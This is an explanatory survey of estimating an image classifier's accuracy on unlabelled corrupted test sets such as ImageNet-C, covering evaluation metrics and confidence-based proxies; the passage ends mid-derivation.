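# Estimating a fixed classifier's accuracy on many unlabelled corrupted test sets, and ranking models without labels

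## The task: one fixed model and a pool of unlabelled corrupted test sets

Label-free accuracy estimation means estimating how often an image classifier is right on a set of unlabelled images. Researchers also call it unsupervised model evaluation, and *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) introduced it under the name AutoEval. Methods are usually tested on a pool of photographs deliberately corrupted with blur, noise, fog and similar effects. One trained model runs on every version of the photographs, and a formula turns its outputs into one score per version. The score is useful if it falls where the model's accuracy falls.

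### Classifiers, accuracy and shift

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one number, a logit, for each of the $k$ classes it has learned. In ImageNet, the benchmark behind most of this work, $k$ is 1,000. Logits can take any value, so a second function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} e^{z_l}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the first class, and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.67. The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions made with confidence 0.67 are right 67% of the time. A model's calibration is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The prediction matrix contains the probabilities for a whole test set, with one row per image and one column per class.

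Accuracy is the share of images whose predicted class $\hat{y}_i$ equals the true class $y_i$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Running the model supplies every $\hat{y}_i$. Only people, or some record of where the images came from, can supply the $y_i$.

Developers normally measure accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) defines distribution shift as the case where a model is trained on one distribution, the source, and applied to a different one, the target. Label-free methods need some limit on what may differ between the two. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common assumption is that the mix of images $P(X)$ changes while the relation between an image and its correct label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the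 same. This is called covariate shift. Without such a limit, the same picture could count as a cup in one test set and a mug in another. Two test sets with identical images could then have different accuracies, and no calculation on the images could tell them apart. Most work also assumes a closed set, meaning that the target images all belong to the $k$ classes the model already has.

Labels for shifted images are scarce because people have to make them, and have to make new ones whenever conditions change. Deng and Zheng give the example of licence-plate recognition, where even a label for every car would miss much of the variety in lighting and weather. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, call it prohibitively expensive to label enough images in every new setting. For the driving dataset in Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021),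 *ACDC*, professional annotators labelled 4,006 scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness pixel by pixel, which took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or roughly 13,000 hours in all. Giving each image a single class label takes far less time, but bad conditions make the right answer harder to see for either kind of label. Parts of the ACDC scenes were unreadable even to people, and the annotators had to consult a clear-weather picture of the same place.

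### ImageNet-C and the benchmarks built like it

The standard pool of corrupted test sets is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied image-processing algorithms to the 50,000 labelled photographs in the ImageNet validation set, using fifteen main types of corruption in four categories, plus one extra type in each category.

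| Category | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | saturate |

Many of the corruptions imitate a physical cause. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and spatter is rain or mud on the lens. Each type has five severities, from barely visible to nearly destroying the picture. Some types vary between images even at a fixed severity. For example, each photograph gets a different fog pattern. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every set has slight JPEG damage in addition to its own corruption.

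Fifteen corruption types at five severities make 75 test sets, and the four extra types bring the total to 95. Each test set is a corrupted copy of the full validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the extra types for tuning, so that researchers could adjust a method without fitting it to the main fifteen. People who estimate accuracy usually don't need to reserve the extras for this, so they pool all 95 sets.

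The pool is useful for estimation because its test sets vary widely in difficulty. The error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich report imply that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, drops from 76% accuracy on the original photographs to an average of about 39% over the 75 main sets. Averaged over severities, its accuracy is 68% under brightness changes but only 23% under impulse noise.

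How large a shift the pool represents depends on the model's training data. The corruptions are new to a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise robustness by the mean corruption error, which is a model's error on each main corruption type divided by that of the 2012 network AlexNet, averaged over the fifteen types. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in 2019, while *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for a seven-billion-parameter network that learned its image features without labels. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) suspect that models trained on web images score well partly because the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, they put ImageNet-C at about 40 from the web collection LAION, against about 70 for six artificial distortions they designed. A very robust model's accuracies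 on the pool will all be high and close together, which makes the sets harder to order.

CIFAR-10-C, also by Hendrycks and Dietterich, corrupts CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, in the same way. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses it with nineteen corruption types at five severities, which again gives 95 test sets, and adds a version for 200 bird species made the same way.

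Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, kept the plan of graded corruptions but objected to the way ImageNet-C treats a photograph as flat. Its motion blur smears near and far objects equally, which a moving camera would not do. Most of their 20 corruptions use the geometry of the scene instead. Their fog, for instance, gives each pixel the colour

$$I = R\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

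where $R$ is the clean colour, $A$ the atmospheric light, $d$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog, so that distant things vanish first. ImageNet has no distance measurements, and there they rely on a network that estimates depth from the photograph. Deng and colleagues take six of the corruptions (near focus, far focus, two kinds of motion blur, flash and fog) at five severities, which gives a second ImageNet pool of 30 sets.

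### The procedure

The experiment itself is short.

1. The researcher takes a trained classifier and freezes it. Its weights do not change from here on. In domain adaptation, a related field, the aim is to improve the model on the new images; here the aim is only to find out how well it does.
2. The frozen model runs on every image in the pool. On ImageNet-C this produces 95 prediction matrices, each with 50,000 rows and 1,000 columns.
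3. The researcher computes one number from each matrix, with the test labels out of sight. Average confidence is the simplest choice.
4. Only then do the labels come out. They give the measured accuracy on each set, and the researcher compares the 95 scores with the 95 accuracies, by a correlation or an average error.

Deng and colleagues do this on ImageNet-C with five classifiers, two of them vision-language models that recognise classes from text descriptions. *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does it with two classifiers, EfficientNet-B2 and Inception-v4. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also follows the rule about labels, using the true test labels only to compute the estimation error.

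The fourth step is possible because each corrupted image keeps the label of the photograph it came from. A blurred photograph of a frog, for example, is still labelled "frog". All 95 sets are therefore fully labelled without any new annotation, and the researcher simulates the absence of labels by not using them until the scores have been computed. Someone with a real unlabelled test set can complete only the first three steps and has to trust the score.

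All 95 sets contain the same photographs, with the same number from each class, so a difference in accuracy between two sets can only come from the corruption. This also rules out label shift, a change in the proportions of the classes, which real collections are unlikely to avoid. Each image keeps its original label, which counts as correct even when corruption at severity five has left little to recognise. The annotators of the driving scenes could exclude a pixel from the evaluation if it was still unclear after they had checked the clear-weather picture. ImageNet-C has no such exclusion, so a model that misclassifies an unreadable image is counted as wrong.

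### Two tasks on one grid

Suppose we put the accuracies of several models in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each test set in the pool. The percentages below are derived from Hendrycks and Dietterich's error rates. Each corruption column averages five severities, so it represents five columns of the full grid.

| Model | Original | Brightness | Fog | Pixelate | Gaussian noise |
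|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72 | 62 | 39 | 27 | 21 |
| ResNet-18 | 70 | 61 | 36 | 43 | 23 |
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 68 | 46 | 45 | 29 |

Data-centric evaluation, which Deng and colleagues call "dataset-centric", compares test sets along a row. The model is given, and the task is to estimate its accuracy on each test set, or at least to rank the sets by accuracy. For ResNet-18 that order is original, brightness, pixelate, fog, Gaussian noise. This kind of evaluation is for someone who already has a model in use and wants to know under which conditions it fails.

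In model-centric evaluation, the task is to rank the models on a given test set, which is one column of the table. Someone choosing a model for a new environment faces this task. On pixelated images, the correct ranking is ResNet-50, then ResNet-18, then VGG-19. Published experiments use many more models. Liu and colleagues rank 140 ImageNet models, and Deng and colleagues collected 180.

Even in this small grid, no single ranking of models holds for every column, since VGG-19 is ahead of ResNet-18 in fog but 16 points behind it on pixelated images. The order of the corruptions also depends on the model. Pixelation hurts VGG-19 more than fog does, while fog hurts ResNet-18 more. A score that measured only how damaged the images look would put fog and pixelation in the same order for both networks, and so would be wrong about one of them. The score therefore has to depend on the model's own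 response to the images. Even a score that does this well enough to compare corruptions for one model, along a row, may do poorly at comparing models on one corruption, down a column.

### What a risk proxy is

Liu and colleagues give a formal definition of such a score. It starts from the true risk of a model $f$, the loss one should expect on an image $x$ with label $y$ drawn from the target distribution $P$:

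$$R(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x, y)$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the risk is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. With $n$ labelled test images the integral becomes an ordinary mean of the losses. Without labels there is no $y$ to put into $\ell$, so a substitute loss $\hat{\ell}$ takes its place, one that needs only the model, the image and possibly some extra knowledge $\varphi$. The risk proxy is the expectation of that substitute over unlabelled images, and in practice its mean over the test set:

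$$\hat{R}(f) = \int \hat{\ell}(f, x, \varphi)\, dP(x) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{\ell}(f, x_i, \varphi)$$

Suppose a model has confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on three images. If $\hat{\ell}$ is the confidence itself, the proxy is their mean, 0.70, and no extra knowledge is needed. Another proxy is the fraction of images whose confidence exceeds a threshold learned from the source validation set, the labelled held-out data from the training distribution. If that threshold is 0.6, then $\varphi = 0.6$ and the proxy is two thirds. Both proxies should rise with accuracy, so "risk" and "loss" are slightly odd names for them, though subtracting each from one would correct the direction without changing anything else.

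Some useful scores do not fit the formula because they are computed from the whole prediction matrix and cannot be written as a mean over images. Liu and colleagues list several and doubt that their own method, which adjusts each image's score separately, could apply to them. These scores are also risk proxies in a looser sense, since they are computed without test labels and should rise or fall with accuracy.

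The two tasks vary different parts of the formula. Along a row, only $P$ changes from one corrupted set to the next. The model $f$ stays fixed, and so does $\varphi$, since it depends only on the model and its validation data. If a proxy adds the model's validation accuracy to its score, all 95 scores shift by the same amount and their order doesn't change. Down a column, $\varphi$ differs from model to model, so the same addition can change how the models are ranked.

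## How agreement with measured accuracy is scored

Running one frozen model over a pool of test sets gives a score and a measured accuracy for each set. Papers summarize these pairs with one or two numbers. The choice of number matters because a score can rank every test set correctly and still be far from the measured accuracy on all of them.

### Correlation, fit and error

Suppose a model's accuracy on five test sets is 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30%. The table shows four invented sets of estimates and their scores on the usual measures.

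| Estimates | Pearson | Spearman | Weighted Kendall | $R^2$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 74, 68, 62, 56 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 80, 79, 78, 77, 20 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 20.8 |
| 60, 70, 50, 40, 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 4 |
| 70, 60, 50, 30, 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 4 |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs of scores $s_i$ and accuracies $a_i$ come to a straight line:

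$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

The correlation equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising line, whatever its slope or height. The estimates in the first row are 38 plus 0.6 times the accuracy, so their correlation with accuracy is 1, even though each is 10 to 26 points too high. Guessing 50% for all five sets would give an average error of only 12 points.

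Spearman's rank correlation is the same formula applied to ranks instead of values, so it depends only on order. In the second row, four of the estimates are almost equal and the fifth is far below them. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is right, even though the points are far from a straight line.

Kendall's rank correlation looks at every pair of test sets and asks whether score and accuracy order the pair the same way. It is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of pairs. The weighted version gives some pairs more influence:

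$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{sgn}(s_i-s_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(a_i-a_j)}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}$$

A common choice of weight is $w_{ij} = 1/\text{rank}_i + 1/\text{rank}_j$, so mistakes near the top lower the correlation more. The last two rows of the table each swap one pair of neighbours. Kendall's unweighted correlation is 0.80 for both, but the weighted version is 0.67 when the top two are swapped and 0.90 when the bottom two are. Deng and colleagues use the weighted version for ranking models, where the user mostly wants to find the best one.

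Kendall's values also tend to be lower than Spearman's on the same data. In *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) ranked 280 networks that recognise the same person across cameras, and one of their rankings scored 0.82 by Spearman and 0.64 by Kendall. For another, much weaker ranking, they also reported that its top network was 5.5 points worse than the true best, which is easier to interpret than a correlation.

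The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted line accounts for. If $\hat a_i$ is the accuracy that the line gives for test set $i$, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

For a line fitted to the same points, $R^2$ is the square of Pearson's correlation $r$, so a paper that reports $R^2$ will show lower numbers than one that reports $r$ for identical results. The equality fails if the estimates did not come from a line fitted to those points. Without such a fit, the estimates in the first row have an $R^2$ of −0.78, which means they predict accuracy less well than guessing the average accuracy every time.

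A measure often has a high rank correlation with accuracy but only a mediocre fit. In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) report that the average confidence of RepVGG-A0, a small convolutional network, has a Spearman correlation of 0.982 with its accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, but an $R^2$ of 0.811.

Estimation error is the only measure in the units a user cares about. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) defines it for one test set as the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, and most papers average this over test sets. Deng and Zheng also use the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight. For the first row, the root mean squared error is 18.9 points, while the mean absolute error is 18.

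### The probit rescaling

Before computing $r$ or $R^2$, several papers rescale the axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Deng and colleagues rescale both score and accuracy. Accuracy is bounded between 0 and 100%, so its relation to a score often bends near those limits, and rescaling can straighten the bend. The probit function maps 0.5 to 0, 0.9 to 1.28 and 0.95 to 1.64, and it goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%. The step from 90% to 95% therefore becomes nearly three times as long as the step from 50% to 55%.

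Probit scaling leaves rank correlations unchanged because it preserves order. It can change Pearson's correlation and $R^2$, so those values aren't comparable between papers that rescale and papers that don't. Distances from the line are also no longer in percentage points. An error of 0.1 on the probit scale is about 4 points of accuracy near 50% but less than 2 points near 90%.

### Estimates, and scores that need a line

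Some proxies are already estimates of accuracy, such as average confidence, which equals accuracy when the model is calibrated. Others are on a different scale. The Fréchet distance, for example, measures how far the features of the test images lie from those of the source images, and a distance of 40 can be converted to an accuracy only by using test sets where both have been measured.

Correlation with accuracy does not show whether a direct estimate is close to the true value. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) use a proxy called the difference of confidences, which is average confidence plus the gap between accuracy and average confidence on the source validation set. For a fixed model that gap is constant, so this proxy must have the same correlation with accuracy as average confidence alone. Liu and colleagues found 0.960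 (Pearson) and 0.988 (Spearman) for both, with Inception-v4 on the 95 sets. But adding the constant reduced the average error from 7.5 to 4.3 points when Guillory and colleagues measured it over one group of ImageNet-C corruptions.

For scores without a natural scale, researchers fit a line. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, give the usual recipe:

1. Run the model on many corrupted copies of labelled images, and record the score and the true accuracy for each copy.
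2. Find the slope $w$ and intercept $b$ for which $w s + b$ comes closest to the accuracies, in squared error.
3. Compute the score $s$ on the unlabelled test set and report $\hat a = w s + b$.

A line can also correct a direct estimate that is consistently wrong. In the first row of the table, it would map an estimate of 71 to an accuracy of 55 and reduce the error on the five sets to zero.

The method needs labelled source images but no labels from the new test set. It also relies on a given score corresponding to the same accuracy, whatever caused the shift. Suppose a line fitted to blur and noise maps a score of 71 to 55% accuracy. If rain also brings the model's score to 71 but its accuracy is 40%, the line will still predict 55%. Each model also needs its own line. Guillory and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance looked nearly useless when they plotted twelve networks together,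 but much better for a single ResNet-18.

They also found a real case of high correlation with poor estimates. One of their scores came from training a second classifier to tell source images from test images, since easy separation should mean a large shift. Across a collection of natural shifts, only the confidence-based scores correlated more strongly with the drop in accuracy. But when lines were fitted on synthetic corruptions, one version of the score gave accuracy estimates that were off by 33.5 points on average, compared with 23.4 for assuming no drop. The correlation measures how well the best line for the natural sets fits, and finding that line requires their labels.

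Proxies are also hard to tell apart when their correlations are all near 1. Peng and colleagues compared seven proxies on CIFAR-10 and found average Spearman correlations between 0.956 and 0.989 on corrupted images. On four natural test sets, the proxies' average errors ranged from 1.8 to 9.0 points. Two of the proxies, one based on prediction entropy and the other on agreement between networks, both had a correlation of 0.987, but their errors were 9.0 and 5.9 points respectively.

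### Why high correlations come easily on ImageNet-C

A correlation depends on how widely the accuracies are spread as well as on how good the score is. Suppose a score equals the accuracy plus a random error with standard deviation $e$, and the accuracies have standard deviation $d$. Pearson's correlation is then about

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+e^2}}$$

With an error of 5 points and accuracies spread evenly from 5% to 75%, $r$ is 0.97. If the accuracies range only from 60% to 75%, as they might for a robust model, the same error gives an $r$ of 0.65. ImageNet-C is much closer to the first case for the networks that most papers use.

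Much of that spread comes from severity. *SwordBench* (2026) measured how far accuracy fell for CLIP, a vision-language model, under each corruption, and found the largest drop at severity five. It left that level out of its experiments because corruption that severe alters the images too drastically. Severity is also easy to detect without labels. In *Robust-GCD* (2026), a method that matches a pool of images against known corruptions identified the right type in all 47 pools and the exact severity in 41. A score could therefore order most pairs of test sets correctly just by measuring how damaged the images are, since 3,610 of the 4,465 pairs formed by the 95 sets differ in severity. The ranking would not be perfect, because the type of corruption also matters.

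The 95 points are also not independent. They come from 19 corruption types at five severities each, and the five severities of one type usually lie along a smooth curve, so a score that is too high for one will probably be too high for its neighbours. Some types also overlap. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) uses a measure of overlap to predict that a network robust to one of the ImageNet-C noises is robust to the others. Small differences between proxies are therefore weaker evidence than they would be with 95 independent points. By the textbook formula, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 0.97 with 95 independent points, and from 0.87 to 0.98 with 19. The true amount of information is probably between these two cases.

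The task is even easier on ImageNet-C because its test sets are all corrupted versions of the same photographs. Some real collections are harder than others for reasons unrelated to image quality, which can make the score disagree with accuracy.

### Stricter checks

One remedy is to fit the line on some corruptions and test it on others. Guillory and colleagues did this on ImageNet-C with two groups of corruptions. One group had the eleven main noise, weather and digital types, and the other had the four main blurs and the four extra types. The errors below are in percentage points, averaged over twelve networks.

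| Method | Tested on blur and extra types | Tested on noise, weather and digital types |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop in accuracy | 32.8 | 32 |
| Average confidence, no line | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences, no line | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Difference of confidences, with line | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Fréchet distance, with line | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Rotation prediction, with line | 9.4 | 8.2 |

Most of the scores pass, so the agreement does not depend only on having seen the same corruption before. But the averages hide some failures, such as on defocus blur and Gaussian blur, where the difference of confidences with its fitted line did worse than plain average confidence. The split also doesn't fully separate similar corruptions, because speckle noise is among the extra types while the other three noises are in the opposite group. Leaving out all four noises together, and then all five blurs, would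 be a harder test.

A related experiment in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) rotates the corruption used for fitting and always excludes it from the test. It scores how well confidence matches correctness rather than the error in estimated accuracy. The choice of corruption made little difference on CIFAR-10 but mattered more on ImageNet, especially at high severity.

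Other studies change more than the type of corruption. Deng, Suh and colleagues fitted lines on the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, then made 200 new sets, each with three corruptions picked at random from ten that look unlike those in the original sets. The new sets fell around the old lines for all four proxies they tried, with larger prediction errors where accuracy was low. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) also changed the photographs. It fitted a regression on 800 transformed versions of the CIFAR-10 test images and tested it on 30 sets made from a separate collection, CIFAR-10.1, with transformations not used in the fitting.

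A comparison at equal severity would be just as useful and needs no extra measurements. The correlation would be computed separately at each severity level, for example among the 19 sets at severity three. A score that mostly tracks severity would then show a much weaker correlation with accuracy. Guillory and colleagues combine all five severities in each group, and Liu and colleagues compute one correlation over all 95 sets, so neither result shows how well a proxy works at a fixed severity.

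### What a few hundred labels would give

An error of 4 points is hard to judge without knowing what it would cost to get the same precision by labelling. If someone labels $n$ randomly chosen images and the model's accuracy is $p$, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 labels and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The average absolute error, which the papers report for proxies, is about 0.8 times that, or 2 points. Guillory and colleagues achieved average errors of 3.9 and 3.2 points with the difference of confidences and a fitted line, which match the errors expected from roughly 105 and 155 random labels per test set. Plain average confidence matches fewer than 30.

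That saving is modest for one test set but large for someone monitoring a model under hundreds of changing conditions. The size of the sampling error is known in advance, and labelling four times as many images halves it. If a proxy is biased under the new conditions, adding more unlabelled images does not reduce that bias.

Choosing carefully which images to label reduces the number of labels needed. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues recommend grouping images by how likely the model is to be right, which can be estimated from its own confidence, and then labelling a random sample from each group in proportion to the group's size. Only variation within the groups then contributes to the error in the accuracy estimate. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the images in one half of a test set and 10%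 in the other. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so the variance is 0.25 across the whole set, but it is only 0.09 within each half. Sampling 144 labels evenly from the two halves therefore gives the same 2.5-point standard error as 400 labels drawn at random from the whole set.

For a CLIP-type model, Fogliato and colleagues found that grouping cut the labels needed by a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10 and five on a set of car photographs, but saved no labels on Dmlab Frames, a set of images from a simulated environment. In theory, proportional sampling is never worse than random sampling. Giving extra labels to the groups with the most variation can do better than proportional sampling, but it can do worse than random sampling if the guesses about that variation are wrong.

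A proxy can also be combined with labels directly. The difference estimator, as Fogliato and colleagues call it, averages the model's confidence over all the images, then corrects this average using a small labelled sample. If average confidence is 68% over all the images and exceeds accuracy by 18 points on the labelled ones, the estimate is 50%. The correction removes the bias on average, and the remaining error is smallest when confidence separates right from wrong predictions. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of estimate to true and false positive rates, including cases where the labelled and unlabelled data come from different distributions.

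## Proxies based on the model's confidence

The simplest proxies assume that a model is right less often when it is less confident. They need no second model or training images, and at most one or two numbers from the source validation set. The six proxies in this section compute a number for each test image and average it over the set. They differ in which part of the model's output they use and in what must stay the same between clean and corrupted images for the estimate to be right.

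### Average confidence

Average confidence is the mean of the model's confidence $s_i$ over the $n$ test images:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Researchers used it as a baseline for years without showing why it should estimate accuracy. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, supplied the proof. A model is perfectly calibrated on a test distribution if, among the images it classifies with confidence $s$, exactly a share $s$ is right, whatever the value of $s$. Averaging over all confidence levels then gives

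$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{correct}\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}[s]$$

Average confidence is the sample mean of $s$, so for a calibrated model it is an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Its variance over $n$ images is at most $1/(4n)$, so its standard error is at most 2.2 percentage points for a batch of 500 images and 0.22 points for the 50,000 images of an ImageNet-C test set. Sampling therefore adds little error on ImageNet-C, and any larger error has to come from miscalibration.

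The proof requires calibration on the test set itself. Suppose the true share of correct predictions at confidence $s$ is $a(s)$. Then

$$\text{AC} - \text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}[s - a(s)]$$

This is the calibration gap, which is positive when the model is overconfident. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, averages the absolute value of $s - a(s)$ instead, so it is an upper bound on the error of average confidence. The error can be far below this bound if the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

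Kivimäki and colleagues tested the link on simulated data with two features and two classes. They trained seven classifiers, none of them a neural network, and recalibrated each one on source data. They raised the share of hard points from 20% to 60% while keeping the relation between features and labels fixed. Across models and degrees of shift, the error of recalibrated average confidence correlated with calibration error at 0.980 when the true class boundary was a straight line and 0.991 when it was a circle. Without recalibration, the correlations were 0.580 and 0.918. One reason is that calibration errors can cancel out in the average. Before any shift, a naive Bayes classifier had a calibration error of 21.4 points in the circular case, but its average confidence was off by only 2.1 points.

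Two weak models account for much of the 0.991. Logistic regression can only produce a straight boundary, so it could not fit the circle. After recalibration, its calibration error on unshifted data was 0.1 points. Under the strongest shift, its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, while its average confidence stayed near 79%. Its confidence did not distinguish hard points from easy ones, so it did not fall when hard points became common. Its good calibration on the source data had depended on that data's mix of easy and hard points.

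### Why confidence stays too high on corrupted images

Confidence usually falls when images are corrupted, but accuracy tends to fall faster, partly because the softmax flattens out near 1. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 8 gives a confidence of 0.9997, and a gap of 3 still gives 0.95, so corruption can shrink the gap by more than half with little effect on confidence.

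Random errors in the logits also raise confidence. *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) writes each logit as an ideal value plus an error, and points out that the exponential in the softmax magnifies the error. Suppose the ideal logits of two classes differ by 1, so the first class has a 73% chance of being right. If corruption adds 4 to this gap, the model chooses the first class with confidence 0.99, and if corruption subtracts 4, it chooses the second with confidence 0.95. When the two errors are equally likely, average confidence is 0.97 and accuracy is 50%.

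Training does little to prevent overconfidence on corrupted images, because a network trained on clean photographs is never penalized for being confident about a badly blurred one. The problem is old and not specific to corruption. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) gives examples of networks confidently misclassifying animals of breeds and species missing from their training data. Liu and colleagues show an artistic rendering that one ImageNet model misclassified with confidence 0.991 and another classified correctly with confidence 0.245.

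The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose $T$ on the source validation set so that confidence matches accuracy there. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51 without changing the predicted class. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that temperature scaling cut the error of average confidence on ImageNet-C from 24.6 to 8.5 points for a DenseNet-121. The remaining error comes from miscalibration that appears only on the corrupted images, which have no labels for choosing a better $T$.

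Early evidence on temperature scaling was mixed. Garg and colleagues found that it helped nearly every proxy they tried, whereas Guillory and colleagues had found average confidence more accurate without it. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that the two studies' models differed in how well calibrated they were before scaling, which neither study reported.

### Correcting for the gap on validation data

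The difference of confidences subtracts the overconfidence that the model already shows on validation data:

$$\text{DoC} = \text{AC}_{\text{test}} - (\text{AC}_{\text{val}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{val}})$$

The name refers to the drop in average confidence from validation to test data. Without a fitted line, the method assumes that accuracy falls by one point for each point of lost confidence.

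Write $g_{\text{val}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ for the calibration gaps on the two sets. Average confidence has an error of $g_{\text{test}}$. Substituting into the formula shows that the corrected estimate has an error of

$$\text{DoC} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{test}} = g_{\text{test}} - g_{\text{val}}$$

The correction therefore removes only the overconfidence that was there before the shift. In the DenseNet results from Garg and colleagues, it reduced the error on ImageNet-C from 24.6 to 13.6 points without temperature scaling, but only from 8.5 to 7.9 points with it. The second reduction was small because temperature scaling had already removed most of the validation gap.

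More recent figures show the same limit. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) reports that average confidence was off by 6.57 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the difference of confidences by 6.44. On two newly collected versions of CIFAR-10, using the difference of confidences reduced the error from 4.82 to 4.69 points and from 7.97 to 7.84. The improvement is 0.13 points each time, as expected if the models were overconfident by that amount on validation data. Nearly all of the overconfidence arose under shift, and the correction can't remove that part.

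The correction can also make an estimate worse. If a model is underconfident on clean images and overconfident on corrupted ones, the correction raises an estimate that is already too high. If the model is overconfident on clean images, the correction hurts only when the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks by more than half under shift. For example, with gaps of 10 points on validation data and 8 on test data, average confidence is off by 8 points and the corrected estimate by only 2. Kivimäki and colleagues' statement that the correction must hurt whenever the gap shrinks is therefore too strong.

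Some of their measurements are also hard to reconcile with the formula. With no shift the two gaps are equal, so only sampling error should remain, about 1 point for batches of 500, but they report an error of 8.5 points for naive Bayes before recalibration. Their recalibrated figures are consistent with the formula, with average errors of 1.6 points for the difference of confidences and 1.3 for average confidence in the straight-line case.

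### Counting the images above a threshold

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, is the share of test images whose confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. Garg and colleagues choose $t$ so that the share of source validation images above it equals the model's accuracy there:

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{val}}}\sum_{i\in\text{val}} \mathbb{1}[s_i > t] = \text{accuracy}_{\text{val}}, \qquad \text{ATC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{test}} \mathbb{1}[s_i > t]$$

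Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.90 on validation data. The threshold is then the confidence value that 80% of the validation images exceed. On a corrupted set, the model's average confidence is 0.75, and its confidence exceeds the threshold on 60% of the images.

| Proxy | Calculation | Estimate | Correct if, on the corrupted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.75 | 75% | confidence matches accuracy on average |
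| Difference of confidences | 0.75 − (0.90 − 0.80) | 65% | the model is still overconfident by 10 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | share above threshold | 60% | wrong images above the threshold are as many as right images below it |

If the true accuracy is 55%, the estimates are off by 20, 10 and 5 points. If it is 70%, they are off by 5, 5 and 10 points, and thresholding does worst. The unlabelled images alone are not enough to tell which is true.

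The condition for thresholding comes from simple counting. The method counts every image above the threshold as right and every image below it as wrong, so

$$\text{ATC} - \text{accuracy} = P(\text{wrong},\, s > t) - P(\text{right},\, s \le t)$$

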